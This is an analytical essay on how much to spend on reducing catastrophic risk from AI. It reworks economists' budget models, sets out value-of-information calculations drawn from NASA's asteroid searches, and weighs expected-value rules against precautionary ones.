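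tolerable risk = 1 − (welfare without the takeover ÷ welfare with a successful takeover)

The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. The table uses a discount rate of 3% a year.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | Largest risk of immediate extinction worth taking |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
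| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner regard 1.5 as realistic. (Their text once gives this result as 0.0028%, but their table has a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%, the figure they use in their discussion.) They conclude that the planner would probably refuse the gamble unless AI was almost completely safe.

This conclusion is less secure than it looks, because it depends on a choice of units. The model measures consumption in multiples of a subsistence level below which people die. The table implies that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level, apparently because consumption is measured in dollars per person per year and subsistence is set at one dollar. With a coefficient of 1.5, a person's yearly welfare can never exceed 2, and 47,000 units already provide 1.99. Growth can therefore add only about 0.01 to a person's yearly welfare, while extinction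 would eliminate all of it.

These settings also make one year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. Jones's figure is 180 years of consumption for a remaining life of 40 years, or about 4.5 years of consumption per year of life. The tolerable risk would rise from 0.28% to about 6% if today's consumption were 100 times subsistence, and to about 20% if the model matched Jones's value of life.

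Jones's answers also vary widely in an earlier thought experiment, in which AI raises growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. With a coefficient of 1, the gamble is worth taking at a risk of up to 33%, but with a coefficient of 2 or 3 the limit drops to 2% or less. If AI would also halve death rates by curing diseases, the limit rises to about 25% even with a coefficient of 3, because people would be exchanging one risk of death for another. None of these figures is reliable enough to justify a ban, but they show why someone might prefer stopping the technology to spending on prevention. If the risk would still be too high after the best available programme, the government should consider delaying the technology.

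Growiec and Prettner then suppose that nobody can stop it, and ask what share of consumption people would give up every year, forever, to make the risk disappear. They use a coefficient of 1 here. In that case their calculation reduces to

share given up = 1 − e^(−*p* × (10.76 + *g*/*r*))

where *p* is the risk of immediate extinction, *g* is the growth rate under AI, *r* is the discount rate and 10.76 is the natural logarithm of 47,000. With a 10% risk, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the share is 87.5%. A 1% risk gives 19%, and a risk of only one in 2,000 still gives 1%.

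About half of the 19% figure comes from the assumption that AI would make the economy grow by 30% a year indefinitely. With growth of 1.75%, people would give up about 11% to avoid a 1% risk, which is still a large sum. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world's underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But their calculation assumes that the payment removes the risk completely, so it gives only the maximum worth spending. The best budget could still be zero if no amount of research would work. Their conclusion may well be right, but it needs evidence that more money would reduce the risk.

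### Jones's optimal budget

Jones includes the effect of spending in his model. He assumes that AI will be built and that a single danger arrives at the end of a period of ten years. Until then, people choose what share of their income to spend on reducing it. At the best share *s*,

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = elasticity × risk × value of life

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01 as a cautious figure. With a 1% risk and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

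Nobody knows the elasticity, and it changes with the amount spent, so Jones replaces it with a curve. In his baseline, half of the 1% risk can be eliminated, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of that, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Even under this pessimistic assumption, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year, or about $5.2 trillion for the United States today, and it would lower the risk to 0.67%.

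Jones changes one assumption at a time, and the best budget stays above 5% of GDP in every case. If spending a year's GDP would eliminate only 20% of the removable risk, the best budget falls to 7.2%, because each dollar removes less risk. If it would eliminate 80%, the budget also falls, to 12.5%, because less money is needed to remove the risk.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of it that could be removed from 0% to 100%, and the share of that removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate from 0% to 99%. Each life was valued at between $5 million and $15 million, and the danger was between 5 and 20 years away. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

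The zeros come from runs in which the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it. If the risk is 0.1% and everything else stays at the baseline, even the first dollar spent brings less than a dollar of benefit, so the optimal spending in Jones's model is zero.

Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the research for Stanford's business school, that he could not say what the right number was, only that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

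### Checking the result in dollars

The baseline result fails a simple check that is not in Jones's paper. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $52 trillion at today's output. It lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point. For 340 million Americans, at $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $11 trillion. Removing the entire 1% risk would be worth only $34 trillion.

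Jones's own figures lead to the same conclusion. He estimates that people would pay at most 60% of one year's GDP to remove all of the removable risk, and a budget of 158% is more than two and a half times that amount.

Jones appears to count all ten years of spending when he calculates how far the risk falls, but only one year when he calculates what people sacrifice. He compares one year's share of income with a value of life that is also measured in years of consumption, which leaves out the other nine years of spending. If the 15.8% were instead a single payment, it would eliminate only about a tenth of the removable risk. That reduction is worth about 6% of a year's GDP, less than the payment itself.

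The next table is based on Jones's assumptions, including his allowance for people having fewer years left to live when the danger arrives, and includes the cost in every year.

| Case | Jones's best budget (share of GDP a year) | Best budget with all ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 0% |
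| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0% |
| Lives worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 4.9% |

Of the twelve cases Jones reports, only the one that includes a future generation still justifies any spending. By a rough estimate, the share of simulation runs with a budget of zero would rise from 33% to 85%. The rule of thumb changes less. Its 1.8% is a share of one year's consumption, so the total is about $340 billion, or about 0.1% of GDP a year for ten years.

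These figures come from the March 2025 version of the paper. Jones's August 2025 slides repeat the simulation results. In the abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), he still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the scenarios he considers.

A larger expected loss would restore Jones's conclusion. If the risk over the decade is 10% instead of 1%, the corrected calculation gives exactly 15.8% again, because a loss ten times as large offsets a cost ten times as large. Valuing each life at $100 million would have the same effect. Under his assumptions about how effective spending is, it becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 2.4%. His result therefore holds for someone who accepts the 10% median from AI Impacts' latest survey and expects the danger within ten years. Someone who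 starts from a 1% risk would also have to give future people a lot of weight. Growiec and Prettner's planner, for instance, values an endless and fast-growing future at about 690 years of consumption for each person now alive. At that value, a 1% risk would justify spending about 11% of GDP a year for ten years.

The other way to restore a large budget is to assume that each dollar reduces the risk by more. Jones's baseline assumes that it takes $33 trillion to eliminate half of the removable risk, but safety researchers who ask for a few billion dollars clearly expect to achieve something with much less.

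### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones also offers a comparison that does not depend on the model. During the pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in economic activity when faced with a disease that killed about 0.3% of people. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so he suggests a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

The 4% was mostly a one-year loss, whereas Jones proposes spending his percentages every year. If the loss is scaled in proportion to the risk, a 1% risk of death would justify giving up about 13% of one year's GDP. Spread over ten years, that is 1.3% a year, close to Tegmark's figure and far below 15.8%.

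It is also unclear how many deaths the 4% loss of output prevented. About 1.3 million Americans died despite the precautions, so the 0.3% mostly describes deaths that people failed to prevent. Some of the lost output came from disruption that protected nobody, and Jones says there is little sense that the 4% was optimal. People also accepted the loss when they could see others dying, whereas an AI programme would need funding before the catastrophe it was meant to prevent had killed anyone.

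### A formula for the best budget

A simpler version of the calculation avoids the problem with units. Let *L* be the removable expected loss, in years of GDP. Let *G* be the total spending, also in years of GDP, and suppose it leaves a fraction e^(−*aG*) of the removable loss. The number *a* measures the effectiveness of spending. Society bears both the spending and the loss that remains, so the total cost is

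*G* + *L* × e^(−*aG*)

An extra dollar reduces the remaining loss by *aL* × e^(−*aG*) dollars. Spending should continue until this return falls to one dollar, which gives

best *G* = ln(*aL*) ÷ *a*, or zero if *aL* is 1 or less

The product *aL* is the return on the first dollar. If the first dollar saves less than a dollar, later ones will save even less, and the best budget is zero.

If a catastrophe that would destroy the equivalent of 120 years of GDP has a 1% risk of happening, and half of that risk is removable, *L* is 0.01 × 0.5 × 120, or 0.6 years of GDP. This is the $20 trillion in the example at the start. Jones's baseline effectiveness corresponds to *a* = 0.69. At that level, the first dollar returns only 41 cents, so the best budget is zero. With *a* = 20, the first dollar returns $12, and the best total budget is ln(12) ÷ 20, or 0.124 years of GDP, which is about 1.2% of GDP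 a year over ten years.

| Effectiveness (*a*) | Cost of eliminating half the removable risk | Best budget, % of GDP a year for ten years | Removable risk eliminated | Gain after paying for the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | $33 trillion | 0% | 0% | $0 |
| 2 | $11 trillion | 0.9% | 17% | $0.3 trillion |
| 4.5 | $5.1 trillion | 2.2% | 63% | $5 trillion |
| 20 | $1.1 trillion | 1.2% | 92% | $14 trillion |
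| 100 | $230 billion | 0.4% | 98% | $18 trillion |
| 1,000 | $23 billion | 0.06% | 99.8% | $20 trillion |

The risk and the value of life are the same in every row, yet the best budget ranges from nothing to more than $700 billion a year. As effectiveness increases, the budget first rises, because spending that achieved too little becomes worthwhile. It then falls, because solving the problem takes less money. At *a* = 1,000, the programme offers the best value for money in the table and costs only about $21 billion a year.

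Tegmark's 1% is therefore too much if safety research works either very badly or very well. With *L* at 0.6, the best budget reaches 1% of GDP a year only if eliminating half the removable risk would cost between about $0.8 trillion and $11 trillion. Near the upper end of that range, the programme is barely worth funding. With *a* = 2, it costs $3 trillion and saves $3.3 trillion, so a small error in any input could turn the gain into a loss.

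The largest budget in the table is close to the largest the formula can give. That limit is *L* ÷ e, or 37% of the removable loss, whatever the effectiveness. For *L* = 0.6, it is 0.22 years of GDP, or 2.2% of GDP a year for ten years. In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb found the same limit for what a company should spend on protecting information, under two broad assumptions about how security spending reduces the chance of a breach. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) includes a section applying Gordon and Loeb's model to controls on what AI agents can do.

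With this limit, we can check a proposed budget without knowing how effective the spending would be. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years can be justified only if the removable expected loss is at least 0.27 years of GDP, or about $9 trillion. If half the risk is removable and the loss is 120 years of GDP, the risk must be at least 0.45% over the decade. Tegmark's 1% chance of a singularity over 50 years is too low, even if every singularity would be a catastrophe, because it comes to only about 0.2% per decade.

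The limit depends on the shape of the curve. If a project achieves nothing until it is complete and then removes the whole risk, it can be worth paying nearly all of *L* for it. A vaccine might be like this, since an unfinished vaccine protects nobody. Most research budgets fund many projects of varying difficulty, so returns diminish more smoothly.

The logarithmic curve for research spending gives a somewhat different answer. Suppose again that a solution will cost between $100 million and $1 trillion, with each tenfold band equally likely. If a solution would remove a $20 trillion loss, it is worth spending the whole $1 trillion, since even the last dollar returns about two dollars. That is 0.3% of GDP a year for ten years. If the range extends to $10 trillion, the best total is about $1.7 trillion, or 0.5% a year. Jones ended his August 2025 slides with a similar figure, calling it straightforward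 to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion a year.

The formula can also be applied to Shulman and Thornley's estimates, although they cover pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. Suppose that half of the 1.85% risk they estimate for the decade is removable. If $400 billion removes 0.1 percentage points, *a* is about 9 and the best budget for all three dangers is about 1.9% of GDP a year. If the same money removes 0.5 points, which they think more likely, *a* is about 64 and the best budget is 0.6%. Both results are rough, because one package cannot determine a whole curve, but they show that a more optimistic view of the same programme can imply a smaller budget.

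The formula leaves out economic growth and discounting, and it treats every dollar as equally easy to give up. This last simplification causes little error when the budget is below a few percent of GDP, but it overstates large budgets. With a 10% risk and Jones's other assumptions, the formula gives 21% of GDP a year, compared with 15.8% when each further dollar is harder to give up.

### One budget for an uncertain world

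Jones's simulations calculate the best budget for each set of assumptions and then average the results. But a government has to choose a single budget before it knows which assumptions are right, and the best single budget can be higher or lower than that average.

Suppose *L* is 0.6, and effectiveness is equally likely to be 0.69 or 20. The best budgets in the two cases are zero and 1.24% of GDP a year, which average 0.62%. The best single budget is higher, about 1.0%, because spending too little when the money is effective is a worse mistake than spending money that turns out to be ineffective. The government loses what it spent if the money is ineffective, but if it spends too little when the money is effective, it leaves in place a large loss that it could have removed cheaply.

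The average can also be too high. Suppose effectiveness is 2, and there is a 20% chance that the removable loss is 2 years of GDP and an 80% chance that there is no risk. If the danger is real, the best budget is ln(4) ÷ 2, or 0.69 years of GDP. If there is no risk, the best budget is zero. The weighted average is 0.14 years, or 1.4% of GDP a year. But the expected loss is 0.4 years, so the first dollar returns 80 cents on average, and the best single budget is zero. Spending the 0.14 years would cost about $4.6 trillion and save about $3.2 trillion on average.

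To choose one budget, a government should calculate the total cost of each possible budget under every set of assumptions, weight those costs by how likely the assumptions are, and pick the budget with the lowest expected cost. Jones's 8.1% would not be the recommended budget even if his model counted every year's spending. In a third of the runs, the best budget is zero and any money spent would be wasted. But the government does not know in advance whether the assumptions in those runs are true, so this result does not mean there is a one-in-three chance that it should do nothing.

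## Deciding how much to spend on study before protection

A government that does not know which assumptions are right can pay for a study before it commits the rest of the money. Tegmark's proposal starts with "studying the issue and deciding what to do about it". The value of information is how much a study improves the expected outcome of a decision. No study can be worth more than perfect information, which would remove all the uncertainty about a question, while imperfect information removes only some of it.

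The government should pay for a study only if some possible result would change what it does. If it would buy the same protection whatever the result, it should do so without the study. Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks* similarly argues that people don't need to quantify risks to decide to turn off the lights when they leave a room, but may need to when resources are scarce.

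### A worked example

Suppose a danger has a 1% chance of being real and would cost 100 years of GDP if it is. A programme costing 0.8 years of GDP would halve that loss. Its expected benefit is 0.01 × 50, or 0.5 years of GDP. This is less than its cost, so buying it now would be a mistake.

Now suppose a study could establish for certain whether the danger is real. In 99 cases out of 100 it is not, and the government does nothing, as it would have done anyway. In the remaining case the government buys the programme and comes out 49.2 years of GDP ahead. Perfect information is therefore worth

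0.01 × (50 − 0.8) = 0.49 years of GDP

or about $16 trillion for the United States. A study that detects a real danger only half the time, with no false alarms, is worth half as much. One that reports too late for anyone to act is worth nothing, however accurate it is.

False alarms also reduce the study's value. If the study always detects a real danger but raises the alarm in 10% of the cases where there is none, the government sometimes buys the programme needlessly, and the value falls to 0.41. At a false-alarm rate of 62% the study is worthless, because an alarm would then mean a 1.6% chance that the danger is real, and the programme breaks even at that chance.

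A study that might move the estimate from 1% to 0.5% or 1.5% is worth nothing for this decision, because the government would refuse the programme at any probability below the 1.6% threshold. The next table shows how the value of perfect information changes with the starting probability.

| Chance that the danger is real | Best choice without a study | Value of perfect information (years of GDP) |
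|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Do nothing | 0.05 |
| 1% | Do nothing | 0.49 |
| 1.6% | Either | 0.79 |
| 5% | Buy the programme | 0.76 |
| 50% | Buy the programme | 0.40 |

Above 1.6%, the government would buy the programme without a study, and a study is valuable because it might lead the government to cancel. A study is most valuable near 1.6%, where the choice between buying and not buying is closest.

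One year of study at 1% of GDP would cost 0.01 years of GDP. In the original example, it would pay for itself if it had at least a 2% chance of detecting a real danger in time. Ten years of study at that rate would need a 20% chance. Even if such a large budget would pay for itself, a much smaller one might detect the danger nearly as often. The example also assumes that an effective protection programme is already available. If nobody knows how to reduce the danger, proving that it is real helps only if the government can stop the technology or the study also finds a remedy.

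Researchers can also study how well the remedy would work. The earlier example had a loss of 0.6 years of GDP that spending could remove, and the spending was equally likely to be very effective or nearly useless. The best single budget was about 1% of GDP a year for ten years. Finding out in advance whether the spending would be effective would be worth about 0.03 years of GDP, or $1.1 trillion, nearly all of it from being able to cancel the programme if it would not work.

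### NASA's search for large asteroids

Governments have already paid to study one possible global catastrophe before paying to prevent it. In 1998 NASA set out to find, by the end of 2008, more than 90% of the asteroids and comets over one kilometre wide whose orbits bring them close to the Earth. An impact by one of these could have global consequences. A 2003 study for NASA estimated that there were about 1,100 of them and that one hit the Earth about every half a million years, or a chance of about one in 5,000 per century.

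The search was cheap. NASA committed about $3.5 million a year to it, according to a message published by SpaceRef, a space news site. Dreier (2019), in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, gives almost the same figures for 2008 and 2009. At that rate, twelve years of searching cost roughly $40 million. The true total is higher, because the US Air Force helped fund the most successful telescope programme of those years and the Arecibo radar observatory had its own budget.

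By 2010 astronomers had found nearly 85% of the large objects, and none of them threatened the Earth within the next century, according to the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010). The estimated long-run average number of deaths from impacts fell from more than 1,000 a year to 91, partly because better models predicted fewer medium-sized asteroids and less damage from tsunamis. In *Uncertainty and Risk at the Catastrophe Threshold* (2019), Boslough reports that the search has since passed its 90% goal. He also notes that although there are no confirmed deaths from asteroids, an impact that killed 100 million people once in a million years would add 100 deaths a year to the average.

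The search didn't move any asteroids, so the fall in expected deaths is not a count of lives saved. Boslough compares the search to looking both ways before crossing a road, which doesn't change the traffic but lets a pedestrian avoid it. The search was worth paying for because it might have found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth, probably with decades left to deflect it.

A rough calculation shows how much that chance was worth in 1998. Suppose that objects the search could find accounted for 800 expected deaths a year, and that a deflection mission would work half the time. The search would then save an expected 40,000 lives over a century, at about $1,000 each. Deflection would cost extra only if astronomers found something to deflect. A $10 billion mission with a one-in-5,000 chance of being necessary adds only $2 million to the expected cost.

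Boslough quotes a much larger sum from the astronomer Martin Rees, who multiplied the probability of an impact by the loss it would cause and concluded that reducing asteroid risk was worth $1 billion a year. That is nearly 300 times what NASA spent each year on the search for asteroids. Rees's figure is the most that would be worth paying to reduce the risk, and the search removed most of the estimated risk for far less.

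Smaller asteroids are harder to find. NASA estimated that telescopes sensitive enough to track most of them would cost $800 million to $1 billion over 12 to 15 years, according to *NASA Needs More Money to Hunt Killer Space Rocks, Report Says*.

If this second search found the objects behind half of the remaining 91 deaths a year, and deflection again worked half the time, it would cost about $400,000 per expected life saved. That is about 400 times the figure for the first search, but still far below the $14.2 million that the US Department of Transportation would pay.

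The National Research Council also considered how much to spend on protection. It concluded that no single answer would satisfy everyone, and described what NASA could do with three different budgets. For $10 million a year, NASA could continue the existing searches and do a little research. For $50 million a year, it could probably find 90% of the objects over 140 metres wide by 2030. For $250 million a year over just under a decade, it could also test a way of deflecting an asteroid.

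### The rise and fall of 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was big enough to devastate a city and had a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. The estimated chance rose from 1.6% to 2.3%, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Riskiest Asteroid Ever Is No Longer a Threat* (2025). On 18 February 2025 it reached 3.1%, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger, according to its *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). New observations cut the estimate to 1.5% the next day and 0.28% the day after. Within a week of the peak it was 0.004%.

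Astronomers expected something like this. The European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes a rise followed by a rapid fall as a common pattern. If the asteroid's possible positions on the day of the possible impact form a line 100 Earths long, with the Earth somewhere on it, and every position is equally likely, the chance of an impact is 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 32 Earths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%. When the line shrinks again and the Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to almost zero.

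When the estimated chance of an asteroid impact was 3.1%, further observations had about a 31 in 32 chance of ruling it out. The observations were cheap and the possible impact was nearly eight years away, so it made sense to wait a few weeks before paying for a deflection mission.

The asteroid then faded from view with about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon. Astronomers had expected to wait until 2028 to see it again, but they found it with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 and ruled out that impact too, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026). *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* reports that two observations reduced the uncertainty more than thirtyfold.

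### Barrett's estimates for several dangers

Anthony Barrett of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, has tried to value research on several catastrophic risks together. In *Value of GCR Information* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), Barrett (2017) avoids putting a price on lives. He asks how much a government could pay for research and still get the same reduction in risk per dollar as it would without the research. If the best known option costs $10 billion, and a study reveals another that removes 20% more risk for the same price, the study is worth up to $2 billion.

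Barrett's example covers asteroids, comets that are hard to see, and nuclear war. The government can track and redirect asteroids for $7.5 billion, or store a year's food for everyone in the world for $1.8 trillion. Barrett assumes that each measure would prevent between 10% and 90% of the catastrophes it applies to, and he runs the model 10,000 times with different inputs. If nuclear war is included, there is an 80% chance that storing food is the better choice, and perfect information is worth $2 billion. If nuclear war is excluded, there is a 99.9% chance that redirecting asteroids is better, and perfect information is worth $400 million.

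The $400 million estimate looks too high. If research changed the choice in only one case in 1,000, and switching doubled the risk reduction per dollar, the information would be worth about $7.5 million. Barrett's formula can give research a positive value even when the best option stays the same, which conflicts with the usual test. The model shows that the best measure can depend on which dangers the analyst includes. But it includes no value for preventing a catastrophe, so it can't be used to judge whether either measure is worth buying. Barrett calls the example highly idealised. He mentions AI as a possible future danger but gives no figure for it.

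### Where the comparison with AI fails

A study of AI risk is likely to be much less informative than a study of an asteroid's orbit. Astronomers have a reliable theory of orbits, which is why a few nights of observation could settle a question about 2032. They can also estimate how many large asteroids exist, so they know roughly how much of the search is left. But nobody can list all the ways AI might cause a catastrophe, or say what share of them researchers have ruled out. In the forecasting panels on AI, long discussions between sceptics and people who were worried did not bring their estimates together.

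Unlike an asteroid's path, the danger from AI also depends on what companies decide to build, so a result about today's systems may soon be out of date. The large asteroids that astronomers have ruled out as threats should stay harmless for a century, but a test that finds one AI model safe is weak evidence about the model that replaces it. A government would therefore have to keep paying for new studies of AI.

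Studying AI can itself change the danger. Researchers who learn how to detect deception in a model produce both information and a form of protection, which makes their work more valuable than the calculation above suggests. But if their work also speeds up AI development, it may be less valuable or even harmful.

### Is it better to wait?

A common objection to early safety research is that it will be wasted, because nobody can know what safety work a technology will need before it exists. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, takes this problem seriously and calls it nearsightedness. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer and then find that another danger mattered more, that regulation was more useful, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done at the time he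 was writing had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

But Ord argued that other kinds of work are best done early. Changing direction helps more the sooner it happens, and so does training, because people have longer to use what they learn. Recruiting one researcher early may bring in many more. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so extra money at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure how much this last reason mattered. He thought that work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much if done early. He also made an exception for specific research that shows whether a risk is credible, since it helps people decide what to do next.

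Ord's case for delay was stronger in 2014 than it is now. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2040, about 26 years away. AI Impacts' latest survey gives a similar date, 2042, for high-level machine intelligence, but that is only 16 years away. Researchers can now also experiment on capable systems, so they have to guess less about what future systems will be like.

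After writing the essay, Ord added an argument from Cotton-Barratt for doing more specific research early. If the danger comes soon, few people will have worked on it, so extra work will matter more. Suppose the danger will come in either five years or twenty, and that total spending on safety will be 20 times as high by the later date. With logarithmic returns, an extra dollar does 20 times as much good if the danger comes early. Suppose that, if the danger comes late, a dollar spent today does only a tenth as much good as one spent nearer the time. With a 10% chance of early danger, a dollar spent today is worth 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 2.09. A dollar saved for later is worth 0.9, because it arrives too late if the danger comes early. On these invented figures, spending today is better whenever the chance of early danger is above about 4%.

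Ord argues in a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, that nobody has enough evidence to say when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan for a wide range of dates without waiting for certainty.

### When study replaces action

A government can also use study as a reason to delay a decision. In the worked example, the government loses nothing by waiting when the chance of danger is 1%, because the programme is not yet worth buying. At higher probabilities the programme is worth buying, and part of the danger may arrive before the study is finished. The next table compares buying the programme now with waiting for a free and perfect study.

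| Chance that the danger is real | Net benefit of buying now (years of GDP) | Wait only if the share of the danger that arrives during the study is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | 80% |
| 5% | 1.7 | 31% |
| 10% | 4.2 | 15% |
| 50% | 24.2 | 1.6% |

Someone who thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real, and is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, should delay protection by no more than about a year and a half to study the danger. The acceptable delay is even shorter for a real study, which would be imperfect and cost money. The government could instead fund the study and the protection programme at the same time, then cancel the programme if the danger turned out not to be real, losing only what it had already spent.

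The National Research Council saw the same problem with asteroids. Deflecting one could take years or decades, so a government might have to start before astronomers were sure that it would hit. The council warned that the decision could come too late if nobody had agreed in advance to act at some probability well below 100%. A programme to study AI could avoid this by stating at the start which findings would trigger which measures, and by paying early for whatever takes longest to build.

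Even the study may not happen. In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but provided no money for the work. Dreier writes that for the next five years the search had less than $4 million a year, below the travel budget for staff at NASA's headquarters. By January 2019 astronomers had found about 40% of the objects.

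## Choosing a decision rule for small probabilities

Nearly every calculation so far uses the expected-value rule, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total. Under a different rule, the same estimates could justify a budget many times larger, or no budget.

### Why weight losses by their probability?

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing account of how to choose rationally. The theory generalizes the expected-value rule by using "utility" to measure how much an outcome matters, so a second million dollars can count for less than the first.

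*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022), a doctoral thesis in philosophy, gives two arguments for maximizing expected value, one of which is about the long run. A government that faces a hundred independent 1% risks of losing $1 billion should expect about one such loss, so it is worth paying up to $10 million to remove each risk. This argument is weaker for extinction, which could happen only once and would leave no later risks to average over.

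The long-run argument can also count against the rule. Kosonen imagines Satan offering a gamble on a coin heavily biased toward tails. He will create an enormous number of happy planets if it lands heads, but if it lands tails, everyone on Earth suffers for fifty years and then he makes the offer again. The prize is so large that accepting always has the higher expected value, but people who accept all 20 million offers will almost certainly suffer for a billion years.

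The other argument, which doesn't depend on repetition, starts from four conditions on a person's preferences. One is transitivity, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Another is independence, which means, for example, that anyone who prefers A to B must also prefer a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B if the other 90% is the same in both cases. A person who meets all four conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility, while breaking one may expose them to a "money pump", a series of trades that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss.

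Under this rule, a 1% risk counts for 1% of the loss, and a 0.9% risk counts for slightly less. This becomes a problem when the possible gain or loss is so large that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else.

### Precautionary rules

A precautionary principle calls for action against a grave threat without waiting until its probability is known. The mildest versions are hard to dispute. In one of them, the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Someone who follows the expected-value rule can accept that, because the rule doesn't require certainty.

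The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a principle for catastrophic harm in 2006 and developed it in his book *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). In its modest form, regulators should count the full expected value of a catastrophe even when it is very unlikely, because people tend to neglect such risks and politicians tend to put off paying for distant benefits. A stronger form adds a margin of safety, like the extra that a household pays an insurer above its expected loss. Where nobody can assign probabilities, Sunstein allows that regulators may sometimes be justified in eliminating the worst case, once they have considered the cost.

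For a 1% risk, the modest form gives the same budget as before. The effect of a safety margin depends on its size and on how effective the spending is. In the earlier example with a removable loss of 0.6 years of GDP and highly effective spending, the best budget was 1.2% of GDP a year for ten years. A margin that counts the loss double raises that to 1.6%. At the much lower effectiveness in Jones's baseline, the best budget is zero even with that margin. The main difficulty is that Sunstein's principle gives no way to choose the margin.

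The philosopher Stephen Gardiner took a narrower approach in 2006. Borrowing from John Rawls, he set three conditions under which it is reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Decision-makers must have little reliable information about the probabilities, they must care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must risk unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner added that the threatened outcomes must also be realistic.

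Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree that AI meets the condition about probabilities. The condition about gains is more doubtful, since Tegmark thinks a good singularity might even overcome mortality. Where the conditions hold, a 1% risk and a 10% risk lead to the same decision, because the rule compares only the worst outcomes.

Because the rule compares only worst outcomes, it is a poor guide to a budget. Suppose a research programme would halve the risk of extinction. Its worst outcome is extinction after paying for the programme, which is slightly worse than extinction without having paid. Applied literally, the rule would reject any programme that left some risk, however much it removed. It could accept a ban that made the catastrophe impossible. Gardiner's conditions are therefore more useful for deciding whether to allow a technology than how much to spend on making it safer.

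### The one percent doctrine

In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind describes a November 2001 meeting about whether Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. According to Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was even a 1% chance of this, the government had to treat it as a certainty when deciding how to respond.

Treating the chance as a certainty resembles Tegmark's sentence but leads to far more spending. It multiplies the expected loss by 100, so the removable loss in the earlier example rises from 0.6 to 60 years of GDP. If spending is highly effective, the best budget roughly triples, from 1.2% to 3.5% of GDP a year for ten years. At Jones's baseline effectiveness, it rises from zero to more than half of GDP.

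The doctrine also makes spending jump at the 1% threshold. If a government takes a 0.9% risk at face value but treats a 1% risk as certain, an increase of a tenth of a percentage point triples the budget, although nobody can estimate the danger that precisely. Faced with ten unrelated threats of 1% each, the government would have to treat all ten as certain, when there is only about a 10% chance that at least one is real.

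A drastic response can be dangerous too. A war fought to remove a 1% threat may well have more than a 1% chance of causing another disaster, which anyone following the doctrine would also have to treat as certain.

### When the precaution is also a risk

This problem affects every strong precautionary rule. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argued that a rule against any choice that might cause serious harm is paralysing, because it forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. A ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal, and a ban on genetically modified crops may leave people hungry.

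The philosopher Neil Manson had made a similar point in 2002. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to require a remedy, the same reasoning can rule out the remedy, because anyone can describe a catastrophe it might cause. He imagined that limits on greenhouse gases might lead to an economic depression, political instability and eventually nuclear war. For AI, a safety programme might speed up the development of dangerous systems, while a moratorium might deprive people of a technology that could have stopped a pandemic. A rule triggered by mere possibility would forbid the programme, the moratorium and doing nothing.

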